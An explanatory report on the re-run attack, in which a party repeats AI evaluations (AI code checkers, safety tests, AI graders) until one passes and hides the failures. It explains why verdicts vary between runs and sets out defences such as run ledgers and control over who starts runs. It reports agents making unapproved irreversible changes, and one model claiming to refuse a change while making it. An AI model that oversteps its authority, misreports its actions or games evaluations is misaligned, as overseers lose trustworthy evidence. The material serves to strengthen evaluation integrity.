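# Re-running AI evaluations until they pass: how the attack works and which rules prevent it

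## What is the re-run attack on an AI evaluation?

In a re-run attack, a party repeats an AI evaluation until it gets the verdict it wants, then presents that result as if it were the only one. This is possible because many AI evaluations can return different verdicts on identical material. An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, or a test in which an AI system judges something else. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and outside auditors run their own tests. Researchers have also begun to use language models as inspectors that read code or data the owner will not show to anyone and report whether it breaks a rule.

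Suppose a software company has a customer that bans a certain component from the programs it buys. The company won't let the customer read its code, so they agree to use an AI checker that searches the code and returns a verdict of "pass" or "flag". The checker misses the banned component in 2% of runs when it is present, and flags the code in 1% of runs when it is absent. A run is one execution of the test, even if someone aborts it before the verdict. The company can start the checker whenever it likes, and it forwards one report to the customer.

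Now suppose the component is in the code. A single run would catch it 98 times in 100, but the company can discard the flagged result and run the checker again, and each new run is another chance of a miss. Eventually a run passes, and the company forwards that report and deletes the rest. The report isn't forged, because the checker did run on the real code and return a pass.

The percentages are only illustrative, but the arrangement is close to a published design. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a system in which a developer starts automated audits, including AI code audits, of its own unpublished source code and sends the resulting certificates to the other side. The paper acknowledges that the developer "may run many audits and disclose only favourable ones".

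### Roles and errors

Arrangements of this kind have four roles. The tested party owns the model, code or data being evaluated. The evaluator conducts the evaluation. The relying party, such as a regulator, customer or treaty partner, acts on the verdict. The initiator can start a run, and so decides whether there is another. In the example, the company is the tested party, evaluator and initiator, and the customer is only the relying party. Papers on the subject use other terms, and use them inconsistently. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) calls the AI checker the "auditor" and the party that questions it the "verifier", whereas Imamura's verifier examines certificates for the relying party.

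The checker can err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

| | Checker passes the code | Checker flags the code |
|---|---|---|
| Banned component present | Miss: 2% of runs | Correct flag: 98% |
| Banned component absent | Correct pass: 99% | False alarm: 1% of runs |

A company with something to hide benefits from misses. A simple ban on second runs would be unfair to honest companies, because about one in a hundred would fail its first run through a false alarm and have no way to clear itself.

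### What the attack needs

The attack works only if the verdict varies between runs and the attacker can both repeat the test and hide the runs that went badly.

How much results vary between runs depends on the kind of test. Imamura's working prototype used Bandit, a rule-based scanner for security flaws, which should report the same findings every time it runs on the same code. A language model's answers can vary for reasons that range from random sampling to hardware arithmetic. Rowstron had an AI auditor examine 21 codebases that accompany computer science papers, then repeated the test after giving the questioning side a wrong paper for each. Eighteen answers changed across three questions that concern only the code, such as whether it is of production quality. The experiment does not isolate chance, because the paper changed too, but Rowstron found that the changed answers were the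 ones closest to borderline, where one would expect a varying checker to be inconsistent. Fixed seeds (a seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices) and exactly repeatable computation aim to remove the variation. Mandatory repeat runs with a rule for combining the verdicts only reduce it, and they fail if the company can repeat the whole set in private.

When the test is software, repeating it takes little time. Rowstron's audits of the 21 codebases took between about 20 and 85 minutes each. At a miss rate of 2%, and if each run errs independently of the others, a company needs 50 runs on average to obtain one miss. At those speeds, doing the runs one after another would take between 17 hours and three days. Limits on who may start a test address this repetition directly, because a company that cannot start runs cannot choose among their results.

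The attacker must also be able to hide the flags, and the surviving report will not reveal them. Selective reporting of this kind is usually called *cherry-picking*, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examined whether outsiders can detect it. (A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change in their data would have changed an automated decision.) Results often varied more between seeds than between honest and cherry-picked reports, so the cherry-picked results looked ordinary. Publishing the seed did not rule out cherry-picking, because the reporting party could have tried many seeds first. Detection from the report is even harder in the company's case, because a lucky pass and a deserved pass are reported identically.

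Advance registration and a run ledger both make it harder to conceal runs. Advance registration requires a party to announce a run before it happens, so that a missing result is noticeable. A run ledger is an append-only record of every run, including failed and aborted ones. Aborted runs belong in it because a party could abort a run to hide the verdict. In Rowstron's protocol, the tested party learns each verdict and must countersign it before the auditor issues a certificate to the questioner. A party that disliked the verdict could break off before countersigning and blame a technical fault. The questioner would notice that no certificate had arrived, but would not know what the verdict had been.

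Imamura recommends that relying parties prescribe the audit's configuration instead of accepting whatever verdicts arrive. That stops a company from picking lenient settings, but the company can still run the prescribed audit fifty times. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor that can sign a statement of what ran inside them, also don't remove any of the three conditions by themselves. According to an article in Lawfare, privacy-preserving computation of this general sort can make the recipient certain that the correct code ran on the correct data and that the result is valid, but all of this is also true of a lucky pass.

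### Honest repetition, repair and selection

Repeating a test is often good practice. When verdicts vary between runs, a single run is weak evidence, and repeating it shows how weak. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can improve AI agents, evaluated each final system three times and compared the spread of the scores with the differences between the researchers it was testing. Nobody selected a favorable result, because the system did not change between evaluations and the paper reports the spread.

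*FAER* (2026), a study of methods for choosing which examples to replay in training, recorded completed, failed and blocked runs in an append-only ledger. In one stage, 9 of 12 runs halted. The other three runs, all from one method, did not halt, partly because that method had reached a late step without undergoing a check that could have stopped it. Reporting only those three runs would have made the method look more robust than it was.

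Honest repetition can involve as many runs as the attack. A company that runs the checker fifty times and forwards all fifty reports gives its customer better evidence than a company that runs it once. Few customers would accept the code if they saw 49 flags and one pass.

Repair is a different case, because the material being checked changes. Suppose the company reads the flag, removes the banned component and runs the checker once more. The flag was correct, but it concerned code that the company no longer uses. Regulators will usually want companies to do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring a developer whose model shows unmanageable risks to address them, and to show through further tests that it has done so, before deploying the model on a large scale. Under such a rule, a failed test followed by a passed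 one shows that the system is working as intended.

A company can claim to have repaired its code when it is only re-running the check until it passes. If it renames a variable and leaves the flagged component in place, the code has technically changed, and the checker gets another chance to miss the component. A commitment, which is a published fingerprint that ties the company to one version of the code without revealing it, would show that the code had changed but not whether the change had anything to do with the flag.

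*Auditor in a box*, an essay that proposes a sealed AI auditor for parties who distrust each other, addresses this problem in its appeals procedure. A party that believes a flag is false may correct the data and run the test again, or propose a second question whose answer would clear it. The essay acknowledges that a dishonest party could use the same procedure to submit slightly altered versions until one defeats the checker. To prevent this, it proposes a public ledger that includes rejected queries and failed appeals as well as successful ones. Repeated attempts to defeat the checker would appear there as a long string of rejections, rather than the occasional correction expected from an honest party.

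The ledger seems the right place to look, though it describes each accepted change in only a few words, written by a language model inside the enclave. Someone still has to decide whether "corrected a misspelled name" is a plausible answer to the original flag. Editing the code until it passes also adds a risk that re-running it unchanged does not, because the party may find a wording that the checker misreads every time. Even a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same code would then pass it.

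### Repeating a test to obtain a failure

An evaluator who wants a company to fail can also use this attack, by testing clean code repeatedly until a false alarm appears and publishing only that result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this takes 100 runs on average if errors are independent between runs. A commercial rival might have a motive to do this, and so might a government looking for a pretext to leave a treaty.

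In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya warns that an agreement between rival states "will quickly collapse under false positives" if the inspecting side treats every technical mismatch as a deliberate violation. A mismatch could also come from a hardware error or from software that misjudged a hard case, and the mismatch alone doesn't reveal the cause. But if both sides get used to dismissing mismatches, cheating can go unnoticed. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. At the false-alarm rate of the running example, one million checks of innocent workloads would produce about 10,000 false alarms even if nobody re-ran a check, and a deliberately manufactured alarm would be hard to tell from the rest.

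Moving the initiator's role to the other side therefore changes who can abuse it. In *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's design, the verifying side alone decides which outputs of a data centre to audit, so the owner cannot use the re-run attack. The owner can read every message that leaves the sealed audit room, but cannot tell from a message how many times the verifier's computer examined a file before sending it. Cankaya's fuller version addresses this by having computers belonging to the two sides and a third party process the same inputs. The system compares their outputs before any of them leave, so an alarm from only one computer would stand out.

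### Where the attack could matter

A developer that tests its own model can carry out the attack most easily, because it holds every role except that of the relying party. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game the process. They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, from developers and outside organisations, on how fully each explained its context, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.86. The lowest-scoring item, with an average of 0.15, was integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure, so they are not evidence that anyone discarded a bad result, but they suggest that readers of such reports often couldn't tell if someone had.

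In a third-party audit, the outside evaluator can start the runs, which blocks the simplest form of the attack as long as the developer cannot also start them. Some proposals would automate the audit and publish the outcome. *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, proposes that auditors and model providers run safety benchmarks inside secure hardware and send the results to a public registry. A registry is less effective against re-runs if a run can end without being recorded.

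The running example is one of a newer group of proposals in which an AI checks secrets that the parties will not show each other. An early one, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), proposes that a publicly known model check the private parts of a program against a user's concerns, and claims only a "soft guarantee" for the result. Baker and colleagues list code inspection by a trained model as one way a state could check another's declarations about its AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure evaluations in which the model stays with its developer, an inspector can trust that the tests ran properly, and the developer cannot see which tests were run. It estimated that such evaluations were one to four years away.

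How vulnerable such an agreement would be to the re-run attack depends on what the checker has to decide. Cankaya points out that checking whether a deployed model is on an approved list is deterministic. A cheat therefore gains nothing by re-running that check. Deciding whether to approve a new model, or whether a model's outputs are evidence of a forbidden use, takes judgement, and states would want an AI checker because they need those judgements made.

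## Why can the same evaluation give a different verdict each time?

The checker in the running example misses the banned component in 2% of runs. The code doesn't change between runs, so the difference in verdicts must come from the checker itself or from the machines and software around it.

### Random sampling

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the answer the same in every run.

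Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much sampling affects safety tests. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. With Llama 3.1 8B, 23.6% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds at temperature 1, and 5.1% did at temperature zero. Larsen's headline figure of 18% to 28% of requests changing label, depending on the model, also counts changes between temperatures, and a run at a different temperature is a different test.

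The unstable requests tended to be borderline, as with the code questions in Rowstron's audits. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. For Llama, this was true of 89% of the copyright-related requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Results on a whole benchmark can vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a safety benchmark five times on the same models at temperature 0.7, and the scores varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a model got "lucky" or "unlucky".

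### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Some of the variation at temperature zero comes from arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, gives an example with three numbers:

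- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the sum in brackets needs 22 digits, but a standard format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

A model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token, and the processor splits these lists into parts so that it can work on them in parallel. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. Someone who sends the same request twice may get different rounding because the server was busier the second time. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is usually why language models' results vary. A common explanation is that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab got identical results when it repeated one large multiplication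 1,000 times on the same data.

These differences are tiny, and they change the chosen token only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Such a near-tie is likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

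The remedy was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the usual software might split a list of 1,000 numbers into four parts of 250, but into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 numbers in the last part. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

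Ordinary kernels are also more predictable than they look. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from unmodified software by holding the processor model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between processors constant. The only truly random step was in certain kernels for compressed models, which let parts of the processor add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. This predictability makes bit-exact replay possible, but it also lets a company that runs the checker on its own machines get new rounding errors with each attempt by changing the batch size, even at temperature zero.

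A change in a response's wording often leaves the verdict unchanged. In Larsen's test at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 17.6% of requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar gap for another safety test at temperature zero, where 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. A flip rate of a few percent is small for a researcher comparing models, but it is about the size of the miss rate in the running example.

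### Long agent runs and changing environments

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small early difference can grow. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. An AI checker that searches a large codebase would probably be an agent.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two sets of tools, at temperature zero and at the temperatures the developers recommend, and ran the whole benchmark ten times in each configuration. The best and worst scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero made runs diverge later but did not make the scores steadier.

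In one of their cases, the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

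*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found even larger differences between runs on an expense reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. It may run out of time on a slow machine, or download a package updated the day before. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an Anthropic post, reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the machines with the most and the fewest resources. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory, and saw fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. In *Benchmarks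 as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and they list changes in outside software among the ways such benchmarks decay after release. A company that controls the machine also controls many of these conditions, so a relying party would have to specify the time and memory limits as well as the checker's instructions.

### AI graders

Many evaluations use a second model to grade the first one's answers, and this grader can give different verdicts on the same answers. To isolate this effect, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, saved the answers of ten models and had four AI graders from Google and Anthropic judge them ten times at temperature zero. Each grader compared a model's answer with a reference answer and picked the better one or declared a tie. The chance that two runs disagreed about the same comparison ranged from 0.13%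 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. These may be underestimates, because the cloud platform could have reused some stored responses.

The disagreements were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so someone who wanted a different verdict on one of those comparisons would have needed only a few attempts.

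Larsen also found that a grader can label identical responses differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 of the requests, but the grader assigned mixed labels for nine of those requests. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, so sampling probably contributed to the variation.

Changing the grader's instructions has a larger effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the grader called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Simple rewording accounted for most of the variation across the models tested. However, rewording the instructions changes the test, and no one could do it if the relying party prescribed the configuration, as Imamura recommends.

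### Silent updates

Many evaluators use a model through an online interface and have no copy of their own. If they request it by a general name, the provider can put a newer version behind that name without telling them. A company could then fail a check on Monday and pass it on Friday with the same code and instructions, because the model doing the checking had changed.

Updating the grader can change both the verdict and how easily someone could get a different one by re-running the test. Ayyagari compared two successive graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Two runs with the same grader disagreed on 5.2% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

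Asking for a dated version avoids silent changes only while the provider keeps that version available. Ayyagari planned a similar comparison with an older Gemini model, but the platform withdrew it during the study. If that happened to a checker, a relying party could no longer repeat an old check to see whether the verdict was typical.

### What a single run misses

The most direct evidence on repeated safety tests comes from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), which examines whether an agent that does damage on a task does so every time. If it does, one run of each task would be enough to find every dangerous task.

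The study used 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer service and IT systems, nine models from six families, and 2,128 runs at a temperature of 0.6. The main protocol repeated 14 tasks eight times and the other six 16 times, with one central task repeated 32 times for three of the models. In that task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident report and move a planned system change forward. The change needs an advisory board's approval, which the records don't contain. The agent should therefore reopen the report, leave the change alone and say that it has refused that part.

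Every run began with a fresh copy of the same database. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state and looked for changes that were not on a list of permitted ones. Khurdi counted an out-of-scope, irreversible change as damage, and a wrong result within the agent's authority as an ordinary failure. Acting without approval counted as irreversible, because resetting the record afterwards would not supply the missing approval. No AI graded the runs, so differences between them came from the agents.

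Most combinations of model and task showed no damage. Where damage did occur, it never occurred in every run:

| Models | Model-task pairs | Pairs with damage | Share of runs with damage in those pairs | Average chance that one run shows no damage in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four used to develop the tests | 80 | 13 | 13% to 38% | 80% |
| Three kept back until the tests were final | 60 | 5 | 13% to 75% | 58% |
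| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 2 | 6% and 16% | 89% |

In the first group, eight of the 13 pairs did damage in only one run out of eight. More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, but the damage was still intermittent. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage only on the approval task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, so a developer would rarely need to re-run the evaluation to get a pass. An auditor would need about 18 independent runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

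Khurdi designed the tasks to make intermittent damage likely, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. The 58% figure comes from five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi set in advance. With so few pairs, the data cannot rule out that up to 45% of damaging pairs of this kind fail every time. The 80% figure may be too low, because a pair that does damage in one run out of 50 would probably do none in eight runs and so be left out of the calculation. Small samples can also overstate how often a model does damage. Qwen3 32B did damage on the approval task in 3 of 8 runs at first, but in 1 of 16 when Khurdi tested it again.

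Some wrong verdicts would not have been due to chance. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused the change but made it anyway. A grader that read only the agent's messages would have counted all 12 as safe refusals.

Khurdi also found that the test software originally restarted a task up to five times after an error and kept only the last attempt. Discarding attempts this way can distort results much as a re-run attack does, though nobody had intended to hide anything. Khurdi limited the software to one attempt.

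### Variation between runs and variation between cases

A checker's overall error rate does not show how much a company could gain by re-running it. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of banned components. Checker A always misses one unusual version of the component, which a tenth of the offending companies use, and always catches the others. Checker B has a 10% chance of missing the component in any run, whichever company's code it checks. An evaluator who ran each checker once on many companies' code would measure about the same error rate for both.

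But re-running checker A never changes a verdict, while every offending company can expect to pass checker B about once in ten runs. The running example assumes that the checker's misses vary between runs, as B's do. Finding out whether a real checker behaves like A or B requires running it many times on the same code.

Researchers can express the balance as an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between cases. Khurdi cites a value of 0.48 from ClawsBench, another benchmark of office agents, so about half of the variation in scores there came from repeating the same task. Khurdi's own data gave 0.21 across the 100 model-task pairs in the last two groups. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ClawsBench measured scores and Khurdi recorded whether damage occurred, but in both studies much of the variation was between runs of the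 same task.

When models are ranked, the choice of prompts can matter more than the grader's inconsistency. Ayyagari found that, with Gemini as the grader, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate. A perfectly consistent grader would have left just as many unresolved, because the main uncertainty was whether another set of prompts would have produced the same order. A developer can't exploit that uncertainty by running the same 500 prompts again, but it could if the rules let it draw a new set for each attempt, since some sets would happen to suit its model.

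Re-running an evaluation also achieves less when the score is an average over many cases, because flips in opposite directions tend to cancel. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmarks tended to be small, and the standard deviation on one with 100 questions reached 4.2 points. Picking the best of several runs would therefore matter mainly for a small benchmark or a score close to the pass mark.

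This protection depends on requiring the developer to report whole runs. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of problems on average and 37.0% in the best of its ten runs. It would solve 52.9% if it could keep the best of five attempts at each problem. The company in the running example needs only one verdict on one codebase, so a lucky pass isn't averaged with other results.

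## How much does a tester gain by repeating a test and keeping one result?

When a test returns only a pass or a flag, the gain depends on the miss rate, m, and the number of runs, k. One run catches the banned component with probability 1 − m. If each run errs independently of the others, all k runs catch it with probability (1 − m)^k, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − m)^k

At the running example's miss rate of 2%, the company has a 51% chance of at least one pass in 35 runs, 87% in 100 runs and 95% in 149 runs. The average wait for the first miss is 1/m, or 50 runs. A better checker makes the company wait longer, but only in proportion to the improvement:

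| Miss rate | Average runs until the first miss | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 50 | 35 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Hidden runs also make a pass much less informative. Suppose one in ten of the customer's suppliers uses the banned component. If every supplier runs the checker once, about 0.2% of those that pass use the component. If every supplier can make up to 100 private runs and forward the first pass, the figure rises to 8.8%, close to the 10% the customer would have assumed without a test. This also hurts honest suppliers, because their certificates look the same as everyone else's.

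### What the runs cost

After a flag, another run costs the company a fixed amount, c, and has a probability m (the test's miss rate) of producing a pass worth V. Running the test again is worthwhile as long as V is greater than c/m. At a miss rate of 2%, this means a pass must be worth more than 50 times the price of a run.

Two studies of AI code scanners give a rough idea of that price. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models look for security flaws in ten small JavaScript projects. Each scan cost 6 to 36 cents on average, so 50 would cost $3 to $18. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned Pillow, a widely used image library, for a much longer list of flaws. One run cost about $161 with a small OpenAI model and about $900 with a larger one, so 50 runs would cost roughly $8,000 to $45,000. A checker that looks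 for a single component would probably be cheaper.

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the value of a large software contract or of permission to release a leading AI model. Repeating the test need not take much longer either, because no run depends on another's result and the company can start them all at once.

### Numerical scores

Many evaluations return a score instead of a pass or fail. Each score may be too high or too low by chance, but the highest of several is likely to be too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value. The gap grows to about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten, 2.0 for the best of 27, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

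*VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, uses a standard approximation for this expected maximum:

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ke))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For k = 27, the formula gives 0.42 × 1.79 + 0.58 × 2.21, or about 2.0.

The coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that spread, its best run would be expected to score about 36.7%, and it actually scored 37.0%. Over a thousand runs, the expected best score would rise only to about 39%, so repeating the test cannot make a weak agent look like a strong one.

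Repeating a test and keeping the best result can still lift a model over a nearby pass mark. If the model's true average is two standard deviations below the mark, about 2.3% of runs will reach it, which is close to the miss rate in the running example. At three standard deviations below, one run in 740 will. For the agent in that example, two standard deviations is 3 points and three is 4.5.

These calculations must use the standard deviation between runs, which is often smaller than the published error bar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. For an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 problems, the usual formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. The standard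 deviation measured between runs is 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the total variance. A developer who repeats the same 500 problems benefits only from this prediction noise.

Selection can inflate scores even if nobody repeats a test. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard of 173 entries scored on the same 500 coding problems. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of problems, ranked the entries again, and measured how far each winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling this excess to 500 problems, they estimated that the two leaders' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The estimate reflects luck in the choice of problems, so any gain from hidden re-runs would be additional.

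### Stopping at the first good result

A 95% confidence interval around a developer's best score usually doesn't account for the choice of when to stop testing. The usual method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time only if the tester fixes the amount of data in advance. A tester who stops when the result looks good is more likely to stop after a run of luck. When that happens, the interval is centred on a lucky estimate and is no wider than if the tester had planned to stop there.

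*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, considers a trial of two equally good treatments in which researchers test for a difference at the 5% level again and again as patients join. With ten tests, they have a 19% chance of wrongly finding a difference at least once. If the trial never ends, they are certain to find one eventually.

Re-running an evaluation is worse than this. The researchers in the trial keep all their data, so early results that showed no difference continue to pull the average back. In a re-run attack, the developer discards the earlier results and begins again. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), which deals with online experiments, calls this "continuous testing until win". The difference in error rates grows quickly:

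| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false finding, all data kept | Chance of a false finding, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The middle column comes from the 1978 paper, and the last one is 1 − 0.95^k.

Statisticians now have "anytime-valid" methods, which let a tester look at the data at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the tester can stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested for one after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false findings, while anytime-valid tests kept the error rate below 5%.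 The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues for such methods on the grounds that nobody can enforce a ban on looking early.

These methods protect a relying party only if the data include every observation. A developer could start a new confidence sequence after each disappointing result and delete the old one. Each sequence would have a 5% chance of error, so the last column of the table would apply again.

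The same is true of Bayesian methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends them for evaluating language models because their conclusions don't depend on why the tester stopped. This holds only if the analyst sees all the results. A customer who sees one pass and knows that flags may be missing has to consider the probability that the company would get at least one pass across all its attempts. For an offending company with up to 100 attempts, that probability is 87%, compared with 2% for a single attempt.

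### When the same cases are missed every time

The formula for repeated runs assumes independent errors, which suits checker B from earlier but not checker A, which always misses the same offenders. Most checkers probably fall somewhere between the two. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at problems, gives each problem its own success rate, p, and averages over the problems:

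1 − average of (1 − p)^k

Applied to a checker, p is the chance that it misses a particular company's violation. Three checkers with the same average miss rate of 2% can then give very different results:

| How the misses are distributed | Offenders with a pass after 1 run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every offender has a 2% chance in each run | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| A fifth of offenders have a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 13% | 20% |
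| 2% of offenders always pass, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average miss rate, offenders as a group gain most from repeating a test when they all have the same chance of being missed on each run. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a related pattern in repeated attempts at maths and coding problems. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across a benchmark falls much more slowly because some problems have very low success rates.

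Unevenness also changes the cost calculation, because each flag makes it less likely that another run will pass. With the second checker in the table, an offender starts with a 20% chance of belonging to the group that can pass. After 30 flags in a row, that chance is about 1%, and a company would do better to alter the code than to pay for another run.

Measurements of AI agents show how wrong the assumption of independence can be. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the agent that solved 34.4% of problems per attempt solved 52.9% with five attempts at each. It should have solved 88% if every problem had been equally hard. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested a computer-operating agent five times on each of 50 tasks. The agent fully completed 42 tasks every time and six never, so allowing five attempts raised its success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%. By contrast, half of the 32 test points in *AgentLens*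 (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, changed between passing and failing over five runs. These studies measured task completion, and a checker's misses could follow a different pattern.

Code scanners are closer to the running example. Wu and colleagues scanned the same version of Pillow ten times, giving the model the same list of 8,115 suspicious places in the code each time. Each run reported between 125 and 147 flaws, but the ten runs together reported 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in only one. All ten runs would have caught a company's violation if it resembled one of the 56, but nine would have missed it if it resembled one of the 55.

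Some of those reports were probably false alarms, so the researchers also looked at 21 real vulnerabilities that Pillow's maintainers disclosed later. Sixteen never reached the model, mostly because the scanner's rules didn't cover them. Code whose only flaw was one of these would pass on the first run, and an honest evaluator would never find the flaw by repeating the scan. The other five did reach the model. Together, the ten runs found four of them, but a typical run found only one, so an attacker would have needed very few attempts.

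Tal and colleagues found more stable results. Across five configurations, the Claude models reported 158 flaws that matched a reference list, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. The list came from a scanner sold by Snyk, which conducted the study. The scoring gave credit for naming the right type of flaw even in the wrong place, which may have made the models look more consistent. But *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results over three identical runs, and it compares several of them to a coin flip. A relying party therefore can't assume that its checker will miss the same flaws on every run.

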